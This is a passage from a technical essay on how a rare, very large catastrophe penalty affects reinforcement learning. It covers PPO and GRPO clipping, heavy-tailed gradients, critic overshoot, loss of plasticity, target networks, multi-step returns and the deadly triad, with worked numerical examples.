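With their setting of c = 3, the catastrophe in the example contributes −3,000 to the objective instead of −10,000. Their agents beat professional players, but their ablations did not test dual-clip separately. The penalty for being killed in the game was also only 1. *Reinforcement Learning for High-dimensional Continuous Control in Biomechanics* (2019) describes a similar upper limit on the ratio.

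The second limit also removes the gradient. According to *UP* (2026), a sample with a negative advantage affects the policy under dual-clip only while ρ lies between 1 − ε and c. At ρ = 10, the catastrophe therefore has no effect, and neither do the safe fast trips, because the ordinary clip removes their gradient above ρ = 1.2. Under standard PPO, the catastrophe would be the only fast trip still affecting the policy, and it would push hard against going fast. Dual-clip makes training steadier by discarding that correction when the agent has moved furthest towards the dangerous action.

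Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, examine this gap in GRPO, a relative of PPO used to train language models. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt and gives every token in an answer the same advantage. They show that the update has no upper limit only when the advantage is negative and the ratio is above 1. Their method keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 whatever the sign of the advantage. A model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 20.7 per cent accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics problems with this method, compared with 17.5 per cent with GRPO. Liu and Chen present the method as a way to stabilise training and do not claim that it estimates expected reward better. If a catastrophe carried a large penalty, the tighter limit would remove its effect on the update once the action that caused it had become more than 20 per cent more likely.

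None of these limits reduces the advantage. In the first update on each new batch, ρ is 1, so a catastrophe at the junction still enters the gradient with an advantage of about −1,000 under both PPO and dual-clip PPO.

### Heavy-tailed gradients

Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, measured how often PPO produces extreme gradients in eight simulated control tasks. The gradients were heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values were more prominent than in a bell curve, and they became more so as training went on. On the first update of each batch, the heavy tails came only from outliers in the advantages, mainly negative ones. None of the tasks had a penalty close to C = 1,000, so PPO can develop this problem even with ordinary rewards. The paper's measure of heavy tails is the fourth root of a statistic called kurtosis, which is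 about 1.3 for a bell curve. For the fast route's returns it is 5.6, which depends only on the risk of a catastrophe and not on C.

Garg and colleagues clipped large negative advantages, choosing the threshold separately for each task, and performance improved on five of the eight tasks. They treated the outliers as errors, which is reasonable if the outliers come from an inaccurate critic. At the junction, however, the outlier is the only evidence of danger. Clipping advantages at −100 would shrink the catastrophe's contribution to the average gradient from −0.250 to −0.025, and the average update would then favour the fast route.

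They also replaced PPO's clipping with a robust average, which divides the data into blocks, averages the gradients within each block, and takes a kind of median of those averages. On seven tasks this performed nearly as well as standard PPO. But with blocks of 100 fast trips, the median block contains no catastrophe, so the penalty would not affect the estimate, whatever its size. A block would need about 700 fast trips to have an even chance of containing a catastrophe.

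Recent theory often assumes even worse noise. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) defines heavy-tailed gradient noise as noise whose variance may be infinite, and lists clipping and normalizing gradients as remedies with proven guarantees. The junction does not meet that definition, because its variance is finite when no return is worse than −C. Plain averaging therefore works there eventually, given tens of thousands of trips. *Open Problem* (2026) notes that nobody has established whether AdamW, the main optimizer for training large language models, has comparable guarantees under heavy-tailed noise. Rewards can also be heavy-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies that case for language models trained on human feedback, focusing on robust estimation.

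Another approach is to get more information from the bad outcomes that do occur. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) train policies to reduce conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Because few observations fall in that range, they fit a statistical model to all losses beyond a threshold and use it to estimate the extreme ones. They tested the method on hedging financial risk, where moderately bad days give information about very bad ones. The junction has no moderately bad trips, so such a model would have nothing to extrapolate from until the first catastrophe.

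## What does one very large target do to the critic?

Before a critic can reduce the noise in the policy gradient, it has to learn the fast route's value from the same rare rewards of −1,000. Each of those rewards also changes the critic's predictions for states where nothing went wrong.

### One update and its neighbours

Critics usually learn by reducing the squared error, ½(target − Q)². The slope of this loss is proportional to the error, so an error of 1,000 produces a step a thousand times longer than an error of 1. If the critic predicts Q(s, a) as a weighted sum of features φ(s, a), the step is

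θ ← θ + η × error × φ(s, a)

Any other state and action with some of the same features moves too:

change in Q(s̄, ā) = η × overlap × error

The overlap is the dot product of the two sets of features. In this example, every state-action pair has an overlap of 1 with itself.

Suppose a side street elsewhere in town resembles the fast route, with an overlap of 0.5, but is perfectly safe and gives a reward of 0.9. The alternative there is a slow road that gives 0.8 and shares no features with the other two routes. The critic predicts the values of the side street and the slow road correctly, and η is 0.1. A catastrophe on the fast route then produces an error of about −1,000. This lowers the fast route's prediction by 100 and the side street's by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50, to −49.1.

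Each later trip down the side street closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after n trips the gap is 50 × 0.9ⁿ. The prediction comes within 1 of the correct value after 38 trips and within 0.1 after 59, when the side street's predicted value is again higher than the slow road's. These counts grow much more slowly than the penalty. A penalty a thousand times larger would lower the side street's predicted value by 50,000, and 103 trips would bring it back to within 1 of the correct value.

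However, an agent that always picks the action with the highest prediction will take the slow road every time. It never makes the first of those trips, so the prediction for the side street stays at −49.1. Underestimates like this tend to last longer than overestimates, which are corrected when the agent tries the action and gets a lower reward than predicted. If the agent chooses at random on one visit in a hundred, it needs about 11,800 visits to make 59 trips down the side street. A replay buffer can speed up the correction if it still holds side-street trips from before the catastrophe.

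Correcting the side street's prediction also undoes some of what the critic learned from the catastrophe, because the overlap works in both directions. Raising the side street's prediction by 49 raises the fast route's by about 25.

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, derive the same product of learning rate, overlap and error for neural networks. The overlap is now the dot product of the two predictions' gradients, and the formula is approximate and holds only for small steps. They list missing data as a separate cause of failure. If the agent never tries an action, a network's updates for other actions still change that action's value, and no data correct it, whereas a table would keep the initial value.

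Achiam and colleagues also prove a condition under which a linear critic's updates are guaranteed to converge. With γ = 0.99 and equally frequent state-action pairs, it requires that a pair's overlaps with all other pairs add up to no more than about 0.5% of its overlap with itself. The overlap with the side street alone is a hundred times that limit. They call the condition extremely restrictive, and critics that violate it often learn well. The condition does not involve the rewards, which suggests that the penalty C determines how large the errors in a linear critic's predictions become but has little effect on whether the predictions eventually converge.

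Working implementations do not always follow the simple formula, in which a larger error produces a larger update. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) tracked one action whose error was usually small and negative but was about +299 when either of two particular states followed. The action's predicted value changed even when the action was absent from the batch, as the overlap formula implies. But it changed by about the same amount whether the error was large or small, which the paper gives as the main reason the values did not reach the optimum. Error clipping can cause this, as can optimizers such as Adam, which scales each step by the recent size of the gradients. If a catastrophe had produced the large error, the critic would have underweighted the penalty.

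### Overshooting in a network

In a network with more than one layer, a long enough step can move the prediction in the wrong direction. The smallest example has two weights, a lower weight v and a top weight w, and predicts the fast route's value as w × v. Suppose both weights are 1, so the prediction is 1, and the learning rate is 0.01. A catastrophe gives an error of −1,001, and each weight falls by 10.01 to −9.01. The prediction rises from 1 to (−9.01) × (−9.01), or about 81.

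The small-step formula would have put the prediction at about −19, but the actual update raises the fast route's prediction by 80 points. A safe fast trip then brings it down to about 3.2, and further safe trips bring it back towards 1, so it never falls below the slow route's 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the catastrophe correctly lowers the prediction from 1 to 0.81, but an ordinary error of 0.2 then changes it by only about 0.00004. Real networks have many more weights and will not usually fail in such a simple way, but they can overshoot for the same reason.

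*Zero Collapse* (2026) reports a reversal of this kind in a bidding task where the reward jumps at a threshold. With two decisions remaining, the true value was about 10 for bids just below the threshold and about 15 for bids just above it. The learned critic's values jumped in the opposite direction, ranking the worse bids higher. The paper traces this to the critic's estimate of what would follow the current bid. It diagnosed a single training run, and the task had no catastrophe penalty, but the result shows that a critic can misrank actions near a sharp change in reward as well as misestimate their values.

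### Why the lower layers are most exposed

The two-weight critic also illustrates an argument by van Hasselt and colleagues about targets that are large throughout training. They write the critic as W h(x) + b, where h(x) is the features that the lower layers compute and W is the top layer's weights. The update to W is proportional to the error, while the update to the lower layers is proportional to the error times W, because the error signal passes through W to reach them. Both the error and W grow in proportion to the targets, so updates to the lower layers grow with the square of the targets.

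Suppose one critic predicts values around 1, with w = v = 1, and another predicts values around 1,000, with w = 1,000 and v = 1. If each prediction is off by 10 per cent, the errors are 0.1 and 100. The second critic's update is then a thousand times larger for the top weight and a million times larger for the lower weight. Van Hasselt and colleagues see no compelling reason for the lower layers' updates to depend on the size of the targets, since the top layer already supplies the right scale. They show that dividing the lower layers' updates by the square of that scale is equivalent to PopArt.

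*Reward Inflation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for agents whose rewards grow during training. If all rewards become I times larger and the critic has adjusted to the new scale, the critic's gradient grows with I², while the policy gradient grows only with I. In actor-critic methods, a learning rate that suits the actor after a change of scale may therefore be far too high for the critic.

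The quadratic rule applies fully only once the top weights have grown. If the critic has learned only from ordinary rewards, the first catastrophe changes its lower layers in proportion to C. But the same update can make the top weights much larger, so later ordinary trips change the lower layers more. In the two-weight example, the top weight grew to nine times its original size, and the safe trip after the catastrophe, which had a target of only 1, moved the lower weight by 7.2.

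### A regression test with one huge target per thousand

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested the effect of rare large targets in a small experiment without reinforcement learning. A network with three hidden layers of ten units received whole numbers from 0 to 1,023 in binary and had to output their values. On every thousandth sample, all 16 input bits were 1 and the target was 65,535, about 64 times the largest ordinary target. They ran each method 50 times on 5,000 samples and chose the learning rate that gave the lowest error over the whole run.

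Plain stochastic gradient descent did best with a learning rate of 10⁻³·⁵, or about 0.0003. Higher rates caused harmful jumps at the large targets, but at 0.0003 the network learned so slowly from ordinary numbers that its error barely fell between large targets. With PopArt, the best learning rate was ten times higher and the network learned much better. RMSprop, an optimizer that divides each gradient by its recent size, performed about as poorly as plain gradient descent.

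Extreme targets are as frequent at the junction as in the regression test, but they are larger relative to ordinary targets, at a thousand to one. The junction is also harder because a trip that will end in a catastrophe looks exactly like a safe one. In the regression test, the huge target always came with the same distinctive input, so a network could in principle learn to predict it and stop making large errors. At the junction, even a critic with the correct prediction of −0.001 makes an error of about 1,000 at each catastrophe, however long it trains.

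That error limits the learning rate even when the critic is a table. Keeping the critic's prediction for the fast route typically within 0.2 of the correct value requires a learning rate of about 0.00008. At that rate, the critic takes about 8,700 fast trips to close half of any gap between its prediction and the correct value.

### Gradient sizes in 57 Atari games

The same group also measured the critic's gradients while training Double DQN, a variant of DQN, on 57 Atari games. They took the median gradient size over training for each game and compared the range that covers 95 per cent of these medians.

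| Treatment of rewards | Range of median gradient sizes across games |
|---|---|
| Original rewards, no clipping | more than six orders of magnitude |
| Rewards and errors clipped to between −1 and 1 | almost four orders of magnitude |
| Original rewards with PopArt | less than two orders of magnitude (about 1 to 20) |

With a range of a million to one, any single learning rate is far too small for some games or far too large for others. But the designer of a single system can tune its learning rate, so differences between games are a weaker argument against a large penalty than they first appear. The measurements also provide little evidence about rare events, since a spike on one update in a thousand hardly affects a median. Tuning does not help at the junction, because ordinary and catastrophic errors occur there in the same task.

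### Large offsets and loss of plasticity

Large targets can also do slower damage by making a network lose plasticity, which means it becomes worse at learning new things than a freshly initialised network. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows that large targets can cause this loss even when the task never changes.

Lyle and colleagues started from an earlier finding that DQN agents lost plasticity in a very simple task. The agent saw an image, earned 1 for choosing the correct label, and then saw another random image. With γ = 0.99, every value includes about 100 from future rewards, while only 1 depends on the current choice. To separate the effect of this offset from that of bootstrapping, they trained networks on an ordinary regression task. The targets were random values between −1 and 1 plus a constant of 0, 8, 16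 or 32. Each network then had to learn new random targets, with either the same constant or none.

The larger the constant offset in the first task, the worse the network learned the second task, even when the second had no offset. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside each layer to a fixed mean and spread, reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

The networks learned features that all pointed partly in one direction and used that direction to produce the constant, although they could have stored it in a single number, the bias of the output layer. With an offset of 100 and no layer normalization, the strongest component of the features grew from the order of a thousand to the order of a hundred million, making it far larger than the components that distinguish one input from another. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes a second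 possible mechanism, in which the squared loss produces huge gradients while the network still predicts the large targets badly, and these gradients can make the weights grow rapidly.

Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, repeated the test with an offset that rose in stages from 0 to 32, to imitate the rising values of an improving agent. They gave the networks 5,000 updates at each stage and averaged the results over 30 runs. Networks trained with squared-error loss became slower at fitting each new set of targets. Networks that predicted values by classifying them into ranges reached about the same error at every offset, which suggests that the damage depends on the loss as well as the size of the targets.

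### A constant offset and a rare spike

These offset experiments do not describe the junction directly. A constant offset shifts every target by the same amount, whereas a rare spike leaves nearly all targets unchanged. Which of the two a catastrophe penalty resembles depends on how often the agent crashes. With C = 1,000 and a reward of 1 for a safe trip, the targets for the fast route have these statistics:

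| Crash rate | Mean target | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | −499.5 | 500.5 |
| 1 in 10 | −99.1 | 300.3 |
| 1 in 100 | −9.0 | 99.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −0.001 | 31.6 |

At the junction's actual risk, the mean is almost zero, so the network has no large offset to store. The results on offsets are more relevant to early training in a task where an untrained agent crashes often, wherever it starts. Most values are then strongly negative and rise towards ordinary levels as the agent improves. Lyle and colleagues tested a similar change when they moved networks from a large offset to none. A penalty on every step spent in an unsafe state can also create a large offset, because the values of those states include many penalties. The experiments used only positive offsets no larger than 100, so applying their results to values around −500 is an extrapolation.

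The regression test with the target of 65,535 is the closest evidence on rare spikes. Lyle and colleagues provide indirect support from image classifiers trained on random labels. They replaced between 1 and 100 per cent of the labels at a time, replacing smaller fractions more often to keep the total number of replacements the same. Replacing 1 per cent at a time did little harm, but larger sudden changes caused much greater loss of plasticity. In a related test, just after all the labels changed, large gradients pushed the inputs of many units in the same direction for all images. Some units then stopped responding to any image, and others became purely linear. A catastrophe also produces a sudden large gradient and could do similar damage. However, the new labels were permanent, while ordinary targets return on the next trip through the junction.

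### Rescaling all the rewards

Dividing every reward by 1,000 avoids large targets without changing the best policy, but it also shrinks the differences the critic has to learn. The penalty for a catastrophe becomes 1, while the reward is 0.0008 for the slow route and 0.001 for a safe fast trip, a difference of only 0.0002.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) tested how multiplying all rewards by a constant affects DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions. The effect was often large, but its direction and size differed between tasks. In a simulated running task, the agent failed to learn when the multiplier was below 0.01. Adding layer normalization changed the multiplier's effect even though the task stayed the same, which suggests that the sensitivity comes from the network and its training.

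Other work rescales rewards by a factor that depends on the data. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) describes a power-grid task in which line failures bring penalties orders of magnitude larger than ordinary costs and make the critic's targets harder to learn. The method therefore standardizes the rewards in each episode to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This keeps the rewards on a steady scale during training but hides how severe a failure is. If 99 of an episode's 100 rewards are equal and the other is a penalty, the penalty becomes about −10 whatever its original size.

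Larger rewards can improve performance. Lee and colleagues multiplied rewards by a factor that grew slowly during training, and average performance improved by about 12 per cent on 30 Atari games and 19 per cent on eight simulated robot tasks. They argue that the growing gradients kept more of the network's units active. At 2 per cent per 100,000 steps, an example rate in the paper, rewards would take about 35 million steps to grow a thousandfold. At the junction, the reward changes a thousandfold from one trip to the next, so the result does not show that a sudden large penalty is safe.

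Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also found that when training targets kept changing, gradients in deeper networks became so small that the networks stopped adapting. Adding connections between layers and changing the optimizer kept the gradients larger and together improved a recent Q-learning method on 90 per cent of 57 Atari games. A designer who shrinks every update until a catastrophe penalty does no damage to the critic therefore risks leaving it unable to learn from ordinary rewards.

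*Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that larger rewards can dominate the training of a critic that several reward functions share. Its experiments kept most rewards within a controlled range and showed no additional instability. That result is reassuring for moderate differences in scale but does not cover a ratio of a thousand to one.

Random noise can destabilise the critic even without large rewards. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to the observations or actions of SAC agents in three simulated control tasks. With the strongest observation noise, the critic of a plain agent controlling a four-legged robot diverged and training did not recover. Loss of plasticity alone tended to cause gradual declines instead. Bootstrapping turns diverging predictions into large targets, so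 divergence can cause loss of plasticity. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps worked best under observation noise. In a task with rare catastrophes, however, a reset would erase what the critic had learned about them, and the critic could relearn it only from catastrophes still in the replay buffer or from new ones.

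## How do bootstrapping and target networks spread or delay the penalty?

The critic first learns about a catastrophe from the action that directly causes it. The decision that matters often comes much earlier, as when a driver turns onto an icy mountain road and later slides off it. With bootstrapped targets, the penalty can affect the value estimate for that earlier decision only through the critic's predictions for the states in between.

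### A corridor with 20 states

Suppose an agent stands at the entrance to a corridor. Turning away gives a return of 0.8. Entering gives an immediate reward of 1 but leads through 20 states with only one action each, and leaving the last state incurs the catastrophe penalty, C = 1,000. All other rewards are zero, and γ is 0.99.

The critic learns the last state's value of −1,000 directly from the reward. The state before it has no penalty of its own, so its target is 0 + 0.99 × (−1,000) = −990. A state k steps before the last one is worth −1,000 × 0.99ᵏ. At the entrance k is 20, so discounting removes less than a fifth of the penalty, and entering is worth 1 − 818 = −817.

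The target network causes a much longer delay. When the critic first learns the last state's value, the target network, which is an older copy of the critic, still predicts 0 for that state. The target for the state before it therefore remains 0 until the next refresh, so the penalty moves back one state per refresh.

| Steps before the last state | Penalty that arrives | Refreshes needed | Updates, at one refresh per 10,000 |
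|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 951 | 5 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 904 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 20 (the entrance) | 818 | 20 | 200,000 |

These figures assume that the critic keeps a separate value for each state and fully fits its targets between target-network refreshes. In a neural network, updating one state also changes the values of similar states, so part of the penalty can reach earlier states sooner, while an incomplete fit can delay it.

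Until the twentieth refresh, the critic values entering at 1, so the agent keeps entering. At one update every four steps, 200,000 updates take 800,000 steps, enough for about 38,000 catastrophes. More frequent refreshes shorten the delay. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) refreshed the target network every 2,500 steps in its Atari experiments. That interval would reduce the number of catastrophes here to about 2,400, but it leaves only 625 updates between refreshes, which may be too few for the critic to match its targets.

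A target network that moves gradually also shortens the delay. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) moved the target network 0.5% of the way towards the critic after every update, so it lagged by about 200 updates. At that rate, if the critic matched its targets immediately, half of the penalty would reach the entrance after roughly 4,000 updates.

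Even without a target network, the penalty takes time to reach earlier states. If an agent learns from each step once, in the order it takes them, the penalty moves back only one state per walk and takes at least 21 walks to reach the entrance. A replay buffer can spread the penalty back without further catastrophes, provided it still holds the relevant steps.

### Multi-step returns

A multi-step target adds up n actual rewards before it uses the critic's prediction:

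target = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ max Q(sₜ₊ₙ, a′)

The penalty now moves back n states per refresh. It reaches the entrance after six refreshes with n = 3 and after two with n = 10. With n = 21, the target for entering already includes the penalty, so no refresh is needed.

Longer targets are noisier because they include more chance events. Suppose each of the corridor's 20 steps carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of the catastrophe. At the first step, a one-step target has a standard deviation of about 31, even if the critic's prediction for the next state is correct. A ten-step target has a standard deviation of about 94, so the critic needs roughly nine times as many samples to estimate the value as precisely.

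Another option is to use λ-returns, which mix targets of different lengths and give each additional step less weight. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2025) compared four values of λ on ten Atari games, and 0.65 performed best, well ahead of one-step targets. In the original corridor, λ = 0.65 would immediately deliver a penalty of 110 to the state five steps before the last one, but only 0.15 to the entrance. Bootstrapping would still have to deliver the rest.

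### What the max operator removes

Suppose every state in the corridor also has a safe side exit with a return of 0. The critic still learns that walking on from the last state is worth −1,000. But the Q-learning target for the previous state uses the higher of −1,000 and 0, so none of the penalty passes back to it. Entering is then worth 1, which is correct for an agent that always leaves in time.

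If the only exit is five steps before the last state, the penalty propagates back only to that exit. Walking past the exit is worth −951, but the state with the exit and all the corridor states before it are worth 0. The states beyond the exit are irrecoverable, as Thomas and colleagues use the term.

The stretch of road before the junction has a value of 0.792 whether C is 300 or a million, because the slow route has the highest value in both cases. The values of early states are therefore a poor measure of how large a penalty the critic has learned for a catastrophe.

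The maximum also passes overestimates back to earlier states more readily than underestimates. When values are stored in a table and the learning rate is 0.01, a catastrophe lowers the fast route's prediction to about −9, but the target for the stretch before the junction stays at 0.792 because the maximum selects another route. After several hundred safe trips, the fast route's prediction rises above 0.8 again, so the maximum selects it and the target rises towards 0.99. If the agent keeps trying the fast route, the route's prediction is too high in this way about two thirds of the time. Double Q-learning reduces this overestimation by using one network to choose the next action and another to evaluate it.

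SAC and related methods have the opposite bias, toward low value estimates. They usually train two critics and use the lower prediction in the target, so an excessive drop in either critic's prediction can pass back to earlier states. In a simulated hopping task, Hussing and colleagues found that an agent with two critics got stuck while the same agent with one critic did not, and they suspect that excessive pessimism was the cause. In some other tasks, using a single critic made learning unstable.

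### Cliff walking

SARSA, an older relative of Q-learning, replaces the maximum with the action a′ that the agent actually takes next:

target = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

This makes it an on-policy method, which estimates the value of the agent's current behaviour, including its random exploration. Suppose the agent in the corridor with exits acts at random 1 per cent of the time. It then walks on from the last state on 0.5 per cent of visits, so on average a penalty of about 5 passes back to the state before, and about 0.025 to the one before that.

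Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking example, which appears in *RL q learning*, shows how the choice of bootstrapping target changes behaviour. An agent crosses a grid with a cliff along one edge. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. With 10 per cent random exploration, Q-learning learned the values of the shortest path, which runs right along the edge, and the agent occasionally fell. SARSA learned a longer path further from the edge and earned more reward during training.

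Raising the penalty to 1,000 and cutting exploration to 1 per cent leaves the expected penalty for each step beside the cliff unchanged. One of the four actions leads over the edge, so each of these steps carries a 0.25 per cent chance of falling and an expected penalty of 0.0025 × 1,000 = 2.5. Moving one row away from the edge adds two steps to the journey, which reduces the return by 2. If the short path has ten steps beside the cliff, its expected penalty from falls is about 25, so SARSA takes the detour. Q-learning stays on the edge and falls on about 2.5 per cent of walks.

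Whether SARSA avoids the cliff edge depends on the exploration rate as well as the penalty. With ten steps beside the cliff, the short path becomes better once random exploration falls below about 0.08 per cent. If exploration gradually stops, both methods eventually take the short path.

Q-learning is preferable when the agent trains in a simulator, where falls do no harm, and will not explore after deployment. SARSA is preferable when the agent learns on a real vehicle or will still choose some actions at random after deployment. Both methods account for randomness in the environment, such as a gust of wind that pushes the agent over the edge, because it affects the rewards and next states in their data. SARSA's extra caution therefore concerns only the agent's own random actions.

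Q-learning acquires some of SARSA's caution when it uses long multi-step targets from a replay buffer without off-policy correction. If an exploratory fifth step once led off the cliff, a ten-step target also applies the penalty to the four earlier steps, even if the current policy would never make that mistake. The added caution is therefore based partly on outdated behaviour.

### How an overshoot reaches other states

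A single catastrophe raised the two-weight critic's prediction for the fast route from 1 to 81. Bootstrapping uses the highest predicted value at the junction, so it picks this overestimate and gives the stretch of road before the junction a target of about 80. If the error lasted long enough to spread back through 20 more states, it would still add about 66 to the value of the earliest one.

In that example, the next safe trip brought the critic's prediction down to about 3.2. A target network refreshed between the two trips would keep predicting 81 for the next 10,000 updates. The stretch of road would then learn a value near 80 even though the critic had already corrected the fast route. The next refresh would copy this wrong value and pass it to the state before the stretch, and later refreshes would carry the error further back, one state at a time.

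A periodically refreshed target network rarely copies a brief overshoot, because a refresh has to coincide with it. If an overshoot lasts ten updates and refreshes come every 10,000, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. But the network greatly prolongs the few overshoots it does copy. A target network that is updated gradually picks up a little of every overshoot. If the critic is linear and the target network moves 0.005 of the way toward it at each update, an overshoot of 80 that lasts one update shifts the target network's prediction by only 0.4.

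Under Q-learning, a downward overshoot usually does less damage to earlier states. When spill-over lowered the safe side street's prediction from 0.9 to −49.1, the slow road was still available with a prediction of 0.8, so the target for the state before the side street would fall only from 0.891 to 0.792.

### The deadly triad

Copied errors can also grow without any new rewards. Function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data can together cause divergence, and Sutton and Barto call this combination the deadly triad. According to *Learning to Play*, earlier work by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that two of the three may be enough for instability.

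van Hasselt and colleagues explain the triad with a two-state example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. The critic has a single weight w and predicts w for the first state and 2w for the second. The first state leads to the second, and all rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. If the algorithm updates only the first state, each update changes w by

η × (γ × 2w − w) = η × (2γ − 1) × w

Raising the first prediction raises the second by twice as much, which raises the next target. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, w grows by 9.8 per cent per update. On-policy data would include enough updates to the second state to pull w back to zero.

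The rewards don't affect the growth rate, just as they don't affect the convergence condition of Achiam and colleagues. If a catastrophe elsewhere pushed w from −1 to −1,000, it would advance the divergence by only 74 updates.

A target network slows the growth but doesn't stop it. The target stays at 1.98 times the old weight until the next refresh, so w almost doubles with each refresh instead of growing by 9.8 per cent with each update. A slightly more flexible critic can recover. When the 2018 study added a second learnable parameter to the same example, the values rose at first and then converged to zero.

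### Soft divergence in Atari games

To measure how often this happens in practice, the same group trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, using 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no correct value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in absolute value. They counted any run with a larger prediction as a case of soft divergence.

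No run diverged without limit, but predictions often rose above a million before falling back below 100. Soft divergence occurred in 61 per cent of runs with ordinary Q-learning and 33 per cent of runs with a variant that reduced overestimation but did not bootstrap from a target network. It was least common in the two variants that did. Soft divergence was also less common with longer targets. With ordinary Q-learning, the rate fell from 94 per cent for one-step targets to 21 per cent for ten-step targets.

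Runs with unrealistic values tended to play worse, but some Q-learning runs with predictions around 1,000 played reasonably well, probably because the critic still ranked the actions roughly correctly.

The threshold of 100 depends on reward clipping, so it does not apply to an unclipped penalty. With C = 1,000, the correct value of the last state in the corridor is −1,000. If the penalty recurred at every step, correct values could reach −100,000. Raising the threshold to 1,000 would leave many overestimates undetected. For example, no return from the junction exceeds 1, but a prediction of 81 would be below the threshold. A designer can instead set separate upper and lower limits based on the best and worst possible returns.

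The experiments also don't show whether large unclipped penalties make soft divergence more frequent, or whether predictions would still recover from it. Recovery could be harder if the agent stopped trying actions that the critic had wrongly rated as disastrous.

Prioritised replay, which draws steps with large errors more often, raised the rate of soft divergence from 52 to 77 per cent with ordinary Q-learning and from 2 to 23 per cent with double Q-learning. At the junction, a critic with the correct prediction has an error of about 1 on each safe fast trip and about 1,000 on a catastrophe, so sampling in proportion to the error would make half of the sampled fast trips catastrophes. Without a correction for this, the critic's value for the fast route would settle at about −30 instead of −0.001. At C = 150, where going fast is the better choice, the value would settle at about −3.6, and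 the agent would wrongly take the slow route.

### What theory says about target networks

Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, analyse the periodic refresh as a single update to the target network. If the learning rate shrinks towards zero over time, as classical convergence proofs require, adding a target network cannot make a divergent method converge. If the learning rate stays above zero, as is common in practice, it can, but the guarantee requires a suitable refresh interval and some regularization, an extra term that restrains the weights.

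The proofs assume that rewards are bounded and that the updates have finite variance. Any finite penalty keeps rewards bounded, so the convergence guarantee applies equally to C = 1 and C = 1,000. The variance still matters, because it grows with the square of C if the risk stays the same. Fellows and colleagues note that cutting off large updates can keep the variance finite, but this would also limit how much the critic learns from a catastrophe penalty.

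### Normalizing the critic's features

Hussing and colleagues studied value divergence when an agent makes many updates per step of experience. In one test, they collected 1,000 random steps in a simulated task and then trained a SAC agent on them for up to 100,000 updates without new data. Its value predictions grew far beyond any possible return, even for actions in the data. Agents trained for longer on the fixed data took longer to start learning afterwards, because they first had to unlearn the extreme values.

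The group attributes the divergence to overestimated values for actions the agent had never tried, which the Adam optimizer then amplified. Keeping the policy close to actions in the data reduced the divergence. In a variant of the test, replacing Adam with gradient descent with momentum almost eliminated it.

The proposed remedy rescales the critic's final feature vector to length 1, so the last layer must set the scale of the predictions. This fully prevented divergence in the test, and on 15 control tasks it greatly improved agents that made 8 or 32 updates per step.

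The experiments used rewards between 0 and 1 and did not include extreme penalties. The normalization would limit how strongly one state's features can amplify an update to another, but the first catastrophe in the corridor would still produce an error of 1,000. To predict −1,000 for the corridor's last state, the last layer's weights would need a length of at least 1,000, and weights that large could also keep updates to the lower layers very large.

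### Q-learning without a target network

Gallici and colleagues remove both the target network and the large replay buffer. Their algorithm, PQN, collects experience from many copies of the environment in parallel and applies layer normalization to the critic. They prove that layer normalization combined with a penalty on large weights makes learning converge if the network is wide enough, even with off-policy data. The combination also stabilised learning on Baird's counterexample, mostly because of layer normalization. On 57 Atari games, PQN matched the median score of Rainbow, a strong DQN variant, in far less computing time, although it used twice as many frames.

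The convergence proof assumes bounded rewards and treats the size of the prediction error as a constant. One source of instability in the analysis is the average error multiplied by the network's curvature, and the bound on that curvature is inversely proportional to the square root of the network's width. Before the critic learns the penalty in the corridor's last state, the error there is 1,000. If the bound were tight, offsetting a thousandfold larger error through width alone would take a layer a million times wider. At the junction, the rare catastrophes add only about 1 to the average error, and the penalty acts mainly through the variance of the updates.

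Penalising large weights can also weaken the catastrophe penalty. In the two-state example, adding w²/2 to the squared-error loss would stop the divergence with a target network. But the same term would make a critic with one weight and a single target of −1,000 settle on −500. Gallici and colleagues warn that strong regularization pulls values towards zero and recommend using it sparingly. They report no tests with extreme penalties. In their Atari experiments, they capped the size of each gradient, which would also limit the effect of a catastrophe.

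*FLASHSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps the target network, a slowly moving copy of the critic, when training large critics for robot control. It also limits the size of weights, features and gradients so that errors do not build up through bootstrapping. The method outperformed PPO and other strong baselines across more than 60 tasks, but the paper describes no test with a rare, extreme penalty.

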